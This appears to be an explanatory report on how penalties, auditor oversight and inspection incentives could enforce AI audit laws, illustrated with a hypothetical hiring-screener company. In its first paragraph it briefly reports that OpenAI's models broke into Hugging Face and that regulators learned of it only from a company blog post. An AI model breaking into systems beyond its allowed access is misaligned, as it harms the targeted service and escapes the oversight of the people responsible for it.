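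The authorities that would supervise Pennard are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 countries had told the Commission about their central contact points for AI supervision, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. In the same article, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complains that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. A regulator that depends on companies to announce their own failures has much the same problem as New York's helpline.

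### Taking a system off the market

A fine leaves a faulty system in use unless the authority also orders a change. Under the AI Act, authorities can order a company to correct a high-risk system, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The Commission can also restrict access to a general-purpose model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Losing a market can cost more than the largest fine. If half of Pennard's €20 million turnover came from the EU, withdrawing from that market would cost it €10 million a year in sales, while the maximum fine for skipping the assessment is €600,000. Pennard could also lose those sales through no fault of its own. If the Commission restricted the language model Pennard rents, its screener would stop working in the EU until Pennard found and tested another model.

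The AI Office can settle a case by accepting commitments from a company it supervises and making them binding. Pennard's supplier might promise, for instance, to test its own screener for bias every three months. If the company breaks its promise, the office can reopen the case and impose a fine. The office must publish these decisions and name the company, which gives customers information they would not get from a private settlement.

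### Deleting models and banning their use

If a company has trained a model on data it had no right to use, deleting only the data would let it keep most of the benefit. The FTC has therefore ordered companies to delete the models as well. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the face-recognition models it had developed from users' photos. Removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult, so a company under a deletion order usually has to start again with lawful data. An order against Pennard would probably cover any version of the model it had adapted with applicants' data, but not the supplier's original.

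The FTC both ordered deletion and imposed a ban in its case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. Between 2012 and 2020 Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in shops in mostly Black or Asian areas. Staff acting on false matches followed customers, searched them or called the police. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

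The December 2023 order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the images it had collected and any models developed from them, and tell others who had received the images to do the same. Before using a similar biometric system later, it would have to test for errors and bias, then keep testing regularly and stop using the system if it couldn't control the risks. Rite Aid had skipped this testing before, and the order allowed the company to do it itself.

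Rite Aid paid no fine. It was already in bankruptcy, so a large fine might have mostly reduced what its creditors recovered. It closed its last shops in 2025, three years before the ban was due to end.

### Compensation

Fines do not compensate the people a system has harmed. Fines in Illinois will go into a fund run by the attorney general, and fines imposed by the AI Office go into the EU's budget. Job applicants seeking compensation usually have to rely on discrimination law. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an American government lawsuit alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The money was for more than 200 rejected applicants, an average of less than $2,000 each.

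A company that restates its accounts can replace every wrong figure. The nearest equivalent for Pennard would be to run past applications through a corrected model and ask employers to contact applicants the original model had wrongly rejected, but most of the jobs would already be filled.

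## Oversight of auditors, and penalties when they fail

Suppose an auditor approved Pennard's original model a month before employers discovered that it was wrongly rejecting people. The auditor may have worked carefully and been unlucky, or may have barely checked the model. Nobody can tell which from the report alone, so somebody has to examine the auditor's files. In financial auditing, a public body does this.

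### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Every firm that audits listed American companies must register with the PCAOB. The PCAOB inspects firms with 100 or more such clients every year and the rest at least once every three years, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). George Kramer, who wrote the article, was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years.

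Inspectors review a selection of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky and a few chosen at random. They concentrate on the parts that matter most to the accounts instead of repeating the whole audit. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that in 2025 inspectors reviewed 64 of Deloitte's audits and looked at revenue in 51 of them.

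The inspectors check whether the firm had enough evidence when it signed its opinion. If it did not, they record a Part I.A deficiency. Suppose the supermarket chain's auditor accepted a computer-generated list of stock without checking its accuracy. The audit would be deficient even if every item on the list was in the warehouse. The PCAOB (2026) warns in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts are materially wrong.

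The firm receives a draft report and has 30 days to dispute it with the board. It can then ask the SEC to review the final version. The board publishes the deficiencies without naming the clients, but keeps its criticisms of the firm's quality control secret if the firm corrects the problems within a year. In serious cases, the board can fine a firm, bar individuals or revoke the firm's registration, which ends its right to audit listed companies.

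### The latest deficiency rates

Ho and Flook give these rates for the six largest firms, by year of inspection:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB reported deficiency rates of 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. In a separate programme for audits of brokerage firms, inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the audits they chose in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

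None of these figures is an estimate of the share of all audits that are deficient, because inspectors seek out risky audits. A deficiency rate can also fall because inspectors chose easier audits or became more lenient.

EY's fall from 28 to 5 per cent is too large to be luck. It is about 3.6 standard errors by the calculation used to compare men's and women's selection rates, and Kramer puts the odds of it happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. Writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget, and a large law firm was telling auditors that there had never been a better time to challenge findings. The previous year's reports on the four biggest firms all carried the same date, but this year's ranged from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last. The spread might mean that some firms had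 persuaded the board to remove findings.

Kramer concedes that this is speculation about a secret process. EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Rates were already falling, and Kramer calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the four firms' rates to between 14 and 17 per cent. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but outsiders can't tell how much.

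### The board in late 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The board has punished fewer auditors since its leadership changed. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 audit-related disciplinary actions in 2025 before the chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five in the rest of the year. Those five accounted for less than 2 per cent of the year's $17.6 million in penalties.

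In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But in November it created five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

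The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has approved a strategy to 2030 and a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval. Umesh (2026) says in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board will focus its investigations on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. An auditor who skipped tests at healthy companies might then attract little attention until one of those companies failed.

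### Four cases

Staff at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, destroyed Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The fine was only $500,000, but the firm had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but this came too late to save the business. Andersen's collapse left only four firms able to audit the largest companies, which made it harder to punish any of them so severely. When KPMG admitted selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, prosecutors agreed to defer its prosecution in return for $456 million and reforms.

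In 2022 the SEC fined EY $100 million, its largest penalty against an audit firm. Forty-nine of EY's staff had sent or received answers to the ethics exam for an accountant's licence, and hundreds more had cheated on other courses. When the SEC asked about cheating in 2019, EY gave the impression that it had no current problem, although an employee had just reported one. The SEC did not accuse EY of getting any particular audit wrong.

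BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm, had hundreds of listed clients. The SEC found that its work for at least three-quarters of them did not follow the PCAOB's standards. Staff copied old working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. In May 2024 the firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from auditing listed companies. The clients had to find new auditors quickly, so shareholders who had done nothing wrong bore some of the cost.

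In June 2025 the PCAOB fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, EY and PwC a total of $8.5 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests. A year earlier it had fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million for similar cheating and for giving investigators false information.

### What an auditor owes, and to whom

A careless auditor may also have to pay damages. Pennard has a contract with its financial auditor, so it could sue if a careless audit let an employee go on stealing. The largest awards tend to come from claims of this kind. In 2018, after the agency winding up the failed Colonial Bank sued PwC, a federal judge ordered the firm to pay $625 million for failing to detect a fraud against the bank. The two sides later settled for $335 million.

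Investors and lenders usually have no contract with the auditor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender who had relied on a careless audit could not sue for negligence, though it could sue for fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that auditors would otherwise owe "an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Many American states now also allow negligence claims by a limited group who the auditor knew would rely on the report. In Britain, the House of Lords held in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) that auditors owe a duty to the shareholders as a body, to help them supervise the company's managers, and not to individuals deciding whether to buy shares.

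Under American securities law, investors can also sue the auditor if a company sells them shares using false audited accounts. The auditor must then prove that it investigated reasonably. Investors who buy shares later on the open market must show that the auditor intended to deceive them or was extremely reckless.

These rules do little for people harmed by an AI system, because most of them require the claimant to have relied on the audit report. An employer that bought Pennard's screener after reading its bias audit might have a claim, but a woman the screener rejected probably never knew there was an audit. Courts are more willing to let outsiders sue when a careless inspection leads to physical injury, which could matter for AI in medicine or cars.

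### IT auditors

The PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 work. The main check is peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of the auditor's engagements, normally every three years. The sample must include SOC work if the auditor does any. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants runs the programme, but the auditor chooses and pays the reviewer, so peer review has some of the weaknesses of auditing itself. A firm that fails must take corrective steps. For serious misconduct, a state board can withdraw a firm's licence, which would end its right to issue SOC 2 reports.

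For ISO certificates, the accreditation body observes some of a certifier's audits and can suspend or withdraw the certifier's accreditation. But the certifier could still sell certificates to customers who don't check for accreditation. Neither system publishes anything like the PCAOB's deficiency rates, and SOC 2 reports are often confidential. If an auditor copied Pennard's test results from another client's report, an employer would be unlikely to notice.

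### AI auditors in California

From 2029, anyone will be able to report misconduct by an AI auditor through California's register. The text of AB 1405 on CalMatters allows the Government Operations Agency to investigate such reports. A violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the register and referring the case to the attorney general or another authority. The auditor first gets written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the decision.

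Removal would be a heavy penalty for a firm that relied on these audits for its income, because only registered auditors may sell them. But the law sets no fines and requires no routine inspections, so the agency would depend on complaints. The client knows most about the audit but has little reason to complain about a favourable report. The auditor's own staff may be a better source, and the law forbids auditors to punish employees who report violations. Auditors must also keep their documentation for at least ten years, so investigators should have records to examine.

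If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. The board can revoke an accountant's licence. An accountant could therefore lose all their audit work over a bad AI audit, while a specialist would lose only their AI audits.

SB 813 requires separate procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The agency must consider misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. A draft analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July would have applied most of these grounds to every registered auditor. The enacted version covers only IVOs, and nobody is required to hire one.

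### AI auditors in Illinois

Illinois has no penalty for careless auditors. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, all fines apply to developers. The lead auditor's signature certifies the results, but the Act specifies no consequence for a false certification.

The attorney general could argue that an incompetent audit does not meet the Act's requirement, and fine the developer for failing to get one that does. That would give developers a reason to choose competent auditors, but it would punish them for the auditor's failure. The Act preserves remedies under other laws, so a developer could also sue its auditor for breach of contract.

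Outsiders would find it harder to sue. Another Illinois statute generally lets them sue an accountant for negligence only if the accountant knew that a primary aim of the client in hiring it was to benefit or influence them. A developer could say that it hired the auditor only to comply with the law.

### Notified bodies in Europe

The EU AI Act is stricter with the notified bodies that assess some high-risk systems. The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's designation. A body that breaks its main duties can also be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, the same maximum as for most breaches by developers. Notified bodies must carry liability insurance unless their government accepts the liability.

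Such bodies can be hard to sue, as a medical device case shows. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it and that testing the implants was not part of its task. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim in 2017, but French appeal courts found TÜV negligent in 2021. An auditor who certified Pennard's management system without testing its screener might well use a similar defence.

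### How much liability AI auditors should face

The case for liability is that auditors can often see faults that nobody outside the company can, and the people harmed by a bad audit have no say in choosing the auditor. An auditor who is not liable for missing a fault has less reason to run an expensive test or risk upsetting a client. A removal procedure that depends on complaints does little to strengthen that incentive.

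But liability could easily exceed what a small firm earns. The Illinois Act concerns incidents that could cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a court held an auditor responsible for 1 per cent of a loss that size, the firm would owe $10 million, or the fees from about 17 audits at $600,000 each. Firms with the most to lose might refuse the work, while those with few assets might accept it, because a firm worth $1 million loses no more from a $50 million judgment than from a $1 million one. If the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers* is right that the profession does not yet exist, a few refusals could leave developers with hardly anyone to hire.

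Fear of liability can also lead auditors to report less. Like the auditors who withheld conclusions about online platforms, AI auditors who feared lawsuits could avoid the hardest questions and check only that documents exist. A rule could require them to give a conclusion on each main risk, or a specific reason for not giving one, but it could not ensure that the conclusions were informative.

A cap on damages is one compromise. Germany caps an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence in auditing a listed company at €16 million, but sets no cap for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, though victims of a large failure may recover only part of their losses. Requiring auditors to carry insurance would make victims more likely to receive some compensation, and insurers might refuse to cover auditors with poor methods. However, insurers have few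 past claims on which to base prices, and some want to exclude AI risks altogether. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow.

The safe harbours they propose for good-faith researchers would also cover auditors, though they want to avoid leaving a gap in liability. A safe harbour would protect an auditor who ran the right tests and missed a fault, but not one who invented the results. With little established practice to go by, a court would have to decide what the right tests were. For the first few years, it may be better to hold auditors liable only for fraud and recklessness, which are easier to recognise, and add ordinary negligence once there are standards to judge it by.

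To catch careless auditors, Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), with power to revoke an auditor's accreditation and with government approval of its standards. The body would need protection from the political pressure that Kramer suspects at the PCAOB. It would also need files to inspect. The audit firm BF Borgers recorded false dates and invented meetings in its working papers, but Illinois lets AI developers forbid their auditors to copy or keep material, so an inspector there might have no such papers to check.

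## Whether penalties bring about compliance

Illinois can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for not getting its first required audit. The developer may still decide that paying the fine is cheaper than complying, especially if it doubts the state will notice.

### Becker's condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a paper that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. A company that weighs only money will therefore comply if

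*q* × *F* > *G*

where *q* is the chance of being caught and fined, *F* is the fine, and *G* is what the company gains from the violation, usually the cost it avoids.

The compliance costs in these examples are invented. Suppose a bias audit would cost the supermarket chain $20,000, and the chain would face a single $1,500 fine from New York City for not having one. The chain would save $18,500 by skipping the audit, even if it were certain to be caught. But the fines are daily and would total $547,500 over a year, so the chain should comply if its chance of being caught is above 3.7 per cent.

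Suppose a large developer has a turnover of $10 billion and compliance would cost it $5 million. A maximum fine of $1 million would never deter it from breaking the rules. If the maximum were 3 per cent of turnover, the fine could reach $300 million, and the developer should then comply if it sees more than about a 1.7 per cent chance of paying that amount.

The value of *q* may be even smaller than these percentages because it is several chances multiplied together. The city's reviewers found one problem where state investigators found 17, so a review had roughly a 6 per cent chance of catching a fault. If the city reviewed one employer in 50, the overall chance of catching a fault would be about 0.12 per cent. The fine would then have to be about $8.5 million to outweigh the $10,000 an employer saved by buying a careless audit.

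*G* can also be much larger than the auditor's fee. If the supermarket suspects that its impact ratio is 0.5, publishing the figure could bring lawsuits and bad publicity. The employers with the most biased tools therefore have the most to gain from skipping the audit.

In Becker's formula, doubling the fine deters companies as much as doubling the chance of being caught. Raising the fine also costs the government far less, because catching more companies requires more staff. But Becker notes that people with experience of the courts generally think the chance of being caught has more effect than the size of the fine. A very large fine may also exceed what a company can pay.

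### The inspection game

Becker's condition treats the chance of being caught as fixed. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, objects that the police react to what people do. If every company complied, a regulator would have little reason to pay for inspections, but without inspections companies would have little reason to comply.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, set this out as a game. With the supermarket and a regulator as the players, the payoffs are:

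| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Supermarket violates | Supermarket *G* − *F*; regulator *R* − *K* | Supermarket *G*; regulator 0 |
| Supermarket complies | Supermarket 0; regulator −*K* | Supermarket 0; regulator 0 |

*K* is the cost of an inspection, and *R* is what the regulator gains from catching a violator, such as public credit. The fine is larger than the gain from violating, and *R* is larger than *K*. With many companies in the supermarket's position, the equilibrium follows in three steps:

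1. If a share *v* of companies violate, an inspection is worth *vR* − *K* to the regulator. It will inspect everyone if *v* is above *K*/*R* and nobody if *v* is below that. It will inspect some companies and not others only if *v* = *K*/*R*.
2. If the regulator inspects a share *q* of companies, violating is worth *G* − *qF*. Every company will comply if *q* is above *G*/*F*, and every company will violate if *q* is below it. Some will comply while others violate only if *q* = *G*/*F*.
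3. The only stable outcome is therefore a violation rate of *K*/*R* and an inspection rate of *G*/*F*.

In a simple model where companies and a regulator respond to each other, raising the fine does not change the equilibrium violation rate. Suppose a company gains $20,000 by violating a rule and is fined $100,000 if caught, while an inspection costs the regulator $5,000 and catching a violation is worth $20,000 to it. In equilibrium, a quarter of companies violate the rule and the regulator inspects a fifth of them all. If lawmakers double the fine, companies violate less at first. Inspectors then find fewer violations and cut back, and companies start violating again. In the new equilibrium, the regulator inspects only a tenth of companies, and a quarter still violate.

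Tsebelis applies this reasoning to regulated industries and shows that rewards for compliance fail in the same way. If the city paid half the cost of each bias audit, *G* would fall to $10,000. The inspection rate would halve and the violation rate would stay at 25 per cent. To reduce violations, lawmakers have to change the regulator's payoffs. If employers had to file their audits in one public database, an inspection might cost $1,000 instead of $5,000, and the violation rate would fall to 5 per cent.

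### When the result holds

The game assumes that the fine exceeds the gain from violating. If it doesn't, every company violates, however often the regulator inspects. This assumption fails for the developer with a $5 million compliance cost and a $1 million maximum fine, so raising the maximum well above $5 million could make a large difference to compliance.

The game also assumes that the regulator gains no more from a large fine than from a small one. If it keeps the money, as the Illinois attorney general's fund does, *R* rises with the fine and the violation rate falls. *Fines as enforcers' rewards or as a transfer to society at large?* (Baumann, Bienenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which fines deterred people more when the enforcers kept the proceeds, even though the chance of detection was the same. But an authority funded by fines may pursue the richest offenders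 before the most harmful ones.

The most important condition is that the regulator cannot commit itself in advance to a rate of inspection. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the theory, discusses an inspector who announces a strategy and is bound by it. With the figures above, a regulator bound to inspect 21 per cent of companies every year would make all of them comply, at a cost of $1,050 per company. Doubling the fine would then let it inspect half as many companies and still get full compliance. But such a commitment is hard to keep, because a legislature may well cut the budget of inspectors who find no violations.

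A fixed annual audit avoids the problem because the law requires every covered company to have and pay for an audit each year, so a run of clean reports doesn't give the regulator a reason to cancel the next one. Becker's condition applies again, with *q* as the chance that the auditor finds and reports a violation and the authority acts on it. Someone still has to check that each company had its audit, but this takes little work if companies must file the reports.

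The same game can arise between auditor and client, however. An auditor who expects to find nothing can save money by testing less, and a client who knows this can take more risks. Companies can also prepare for an audit if they know its date. Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort and Financial Reporting Quality*, studied the checks that large accounting firms carry out on their own audits. Staff can often predict these checks, and teams worked harder on the audits that the firm went on to inspect. After a good rating, their effort fell back to its earlier level.

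### Testing the game on people

Rauhut and Junker tested the theory on 196 people in a laboratory at the University of Leipzig, who played 30 rounds in groups of four. Two players in each group could steal from each other. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Each of the two had an inspector, who could give up 5 points to check on them and received 10 for catching a theft. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the others. Some sessions began with the light punishment and others with the heavy one, so practice alone could not explain a difference between the two.

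According to the theory, players should steal half the time under either punishment, while the inspection rate should fall from 83 to 20 per cent when the punishment is heavier. Inspectors did check less under the heavier punishment, but the drop was smaller than predicted, and players also stole less. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are less strategic than the theory assumes. A company with a legal department might act more strategically than these players did.

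The theory was more accurate about the effects of changing the regulator's payoffs. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), a later experiment with 200 people, found that larger rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also led to more inspections, which it does not predict.

### Whether inspecting auditors improved audits

Financial auditing offers evidence from outside the laboratory. By 2009 auditors were reporting fewer and fewer serious weaknesses in companies' financial controls, and American regulators suspected that the auditors were missing some. From 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls.

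DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, examined audit opinions on internal controls for the financial years 2010 to 2013. They compared each audit firm with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected every firm in a given year. Firms gave more adverse opinions after inspectors had found more faults in their work on controls. The predicted share of adverse opinions rose from 2.0 per cent at the 10th percentile of deficiency rates to 5.2 per cent at the 90th.

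DeFond and Lennox found that the additional adverse opinions tended to go to companies whose accounts contained material errors, which is evidence that auditors had not simply become more cautious after criticism. Audit fees also rose at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, which suggests that those firms were doing more work.

DeFond and Lennox had no uninspected American firms for comparison. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors outside the United States, where some governments do not let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported serious control weaknesses more often, and their clients manipulated profits less. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, but this is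 fairly strong evidence that inspection helped.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied how investors responded to PCAOB inspections of audit firms, which began at different times for different firms. After inspections began, the share prices of the firms' clients reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses, as they should if investors trust the figures more. This measures trust in the figures rather than their accuracy, and two of the three researchers held positions at the PCAOB.

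Inspections can affect audits that inspectors do not review. In *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, Aobdia found that after inspectors faulted one audit, auditors also put more effort into other audits by the same office or partner.

None of these studies isolates the effect of fines, which seldom follow an inspection. DeFond and Lennox note that a poor inspection can hurt an auditor's pay and chances of promotion, so consequences for individuals may explain part of the improvement. The factories in Gujarat faced the same penalties under both audit systems but polluted less under the one that produced honest reports. For AI companies, better detection may likewise improve compliance more than larger fines would.

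### When a fine becomes a price

A fine can even increase the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind if they were late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

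At the six centres that introduced the fine, average late arrivals rose from 8.0 a week beforehand to 16.4 while it was in force. At the four centres without a fine, the average went from 10.0 to 9.2. The increase persisted after the fine was removed, with the six centres averaging 18.7 late arrivals a week over the last four weeks.

Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had worried about some unspecified consequence of being late too often, and learned from the fine the worst that could happen. They don't claim that every fine works this way, and they expect a very large one would have stopped the lateness.

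The Haifa finding is famous but rests on a few centres and a small fine. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues presented a similar situation to people in an online survey, and the fine reduced how late they expected to be. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but the result is a reason not to generalise from Haifa.

A supermarket manager probably feels less guilt about breaking a city rule than a parent feels about keeping a teacher waiting. But a manager who would have bought a bias audit because the law required one might reconsider after learning the fine was $500. Authorities can make a fine seem less like a fee by raising it for repeated violations, or by ordering the company to stop using the tool until it is audited.

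### Paper compliance

The accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known case against relying on audits in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). By then auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors often checked an organisation's management systems rather than its work, and that organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit. The checks could then reassure the public without improving teaching or medical treatment.

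Penalties can make this worse, because a missing document is much easier to prove than a careless test. If Pennard could be fined for gaps in its risk register but not for weak bias tests, it would probably assign its spare engineer to the register. Brundage and colleagues also warn that frontier AI auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

Audit firms make a similar complaint about the PCAOB. Its inspectors found deficiencies in 31 per cent of the 4,668 audits they reviewed at the largest firms between 2009 and 2022, but fewer than 1 per cent of the audits led to a major restatement of the accounts. NACD, an American association of company directors, published these figures from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group. The industry concludes that a deficiency is not the same as a failed audit, and the PCAOB accepts this. However, some accounts may have been wrong without anyone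 discovering it. According to DeFond and Lennox, the PCAOB also says it does not fault an auditor for missing paperwork if other persuasive evidence shows that the auditor did the work.

Regulators can discourage paper compliance by checking results as well as documents. An inspector who reran a sample of Pennard's bias tests could detect a biased model even if the register was well kept.

### Penalties and candid records

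A company may also avoid writing down what an auditor needs to know. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which generally lets a client keep legal advice confidential. The firm's stated aim is to fix gaps before regulators find them, which would help applicants. But confidentiality could also protect an employer that found a gap and didn't fix it.

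Penalties may lead some companies to avoid testing their systems. Suppose Pennard's screener marks down applicants over fifty, and the fine for this is $500,000. If Pennard never tests for age bias, there might be a 10 per cent chance that somebody else finds it, for an expected fine of $50,000. If Pennard runs the test and records the result, the regulator may ask for the file, and the chance might rise to 40 per cent, for an expected fine of $200,000. Correcting the model would not erase the evidence of past violations, so testing would increase Pennard's expected fine by $150,000.

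Credit for self-reporting can reverse this. If the fine fell to $25,000 for a company that promptly reported and corrected a fault, testing would be Pennard's cheapest choice. The EU AI Act requires authorities setting a fine to consider whether the company reported its own breach. But too large a discount would let a company break the rules for years and confess just before an audit. In Achim and Knoepfle's model (*Relational enforcement*, 2024), a regulator does best by inspecting at fixed intervals and suspending inspections while a company admits that it is in breach and pays fines.

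Lawmakers can also reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment, as American securities law does and the EU AI Act does not. These penalties alone would not make Pennard test for age bias, because it can't conceal bias it doesn't know about, so the law would also have to require the test.

Whistleblowers make concealment riskier. If ten engineers know about a fault, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent. The SEC encourages such reports by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. California's 2025 law on frontier developers protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. An engineer who expects never to work in the industry again after reporting may need a reward as well as legal protection.

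### Staying outside the law's scope

A company can also change its practices so that the law doesn't apply. Suppose a lawyer charges the supermarket $2,000 to rewrite its hiring policy so that a recruiter's opinion counts as much as Pennard's score, which would arguably take it outside New York's narrow definition. This costs less than a $20,000 audit whatever the fine, so a higher fine could lead more employers to avoid the law's scope instead of complying.

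Applicants might benefit if recruiters started to exercise their own judgement, but if the policy changed and recruiters' behaviour did not, applicants would lose the protection of an audit and get nothing in return. Lawmakers can make this kind of avoidance harder by basing the law's scope on facts that employers cannot easily change, such as whether they use software to score applicants at all. They could also require an employer that claims an exemption to file a signed explanation. The city could then distinguish exempt employers from those ignoring the law, and could punish false explanations.

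### Customers, insurers and government buyers

Customers can demand an audit even if no law requires one. If the supermarket pays Pennard $200,000 a year and refuses to renew without a bias audit, Pennard has good reason to spend $20,000 on one, whether or not a regulator would catch it for not having one. Demand for SOC 2 reports works this way. But employers want security reports because a leak would hurt them too, whereas they may never hear from the people a biased model rejects.

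Audit clients don't always act on unfavourable inspection reports. DeFond and Lennox cite research in which American auditors lost no significant market share after such reports, and interviews in which auditors said their clients took little interest in the details. Aobdia, however, found that a client was more likely to change auditors after inspectors faulted its own audit. Some may have wanted a better auditor, and others may have left because theirs had become stricter.

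An insurer has its own money at stake. If Pennard's liability policy costs $60,000 a year and the insurer takes 30 per cent off for a good bias audit, the $18,000 discount nearly pays for the audit. But the insurer cares only about claims it might have to pay, and few rejected applicants sue. An insurer that excludes AI risks from its policies has no reason to ask for an audit.

Governments can make audits a condition of what they buy, without having to prove that anyone broke a law. Brundage and colleagues want them to do this for frontier AI, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence, and to insist that suppliers carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Such conditions affect only companies that want government contracts, and their effect depends on what the buyer values. When Ontario chose its AI scribes, it gave accuracy only 4 per cent of the marks.

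Control over access to a market is stronger still. A developer that needs a certificate before it can sell has to prove compliance before it earns anything, so the authority does not have to discover a violation afterwards. Certification delays good products along with bad ones, and small companies may struggle to pay for the assessment. Withdrawing a product already on sale is harder, especially if many businesses depend on it. A regulator could remove Pennard's screener with little disruption, but it would hesitate to block the language model it runs on if thousands of other companies were using that model. The model's supplier would know this and might take the threat less seriously than Pennard would.
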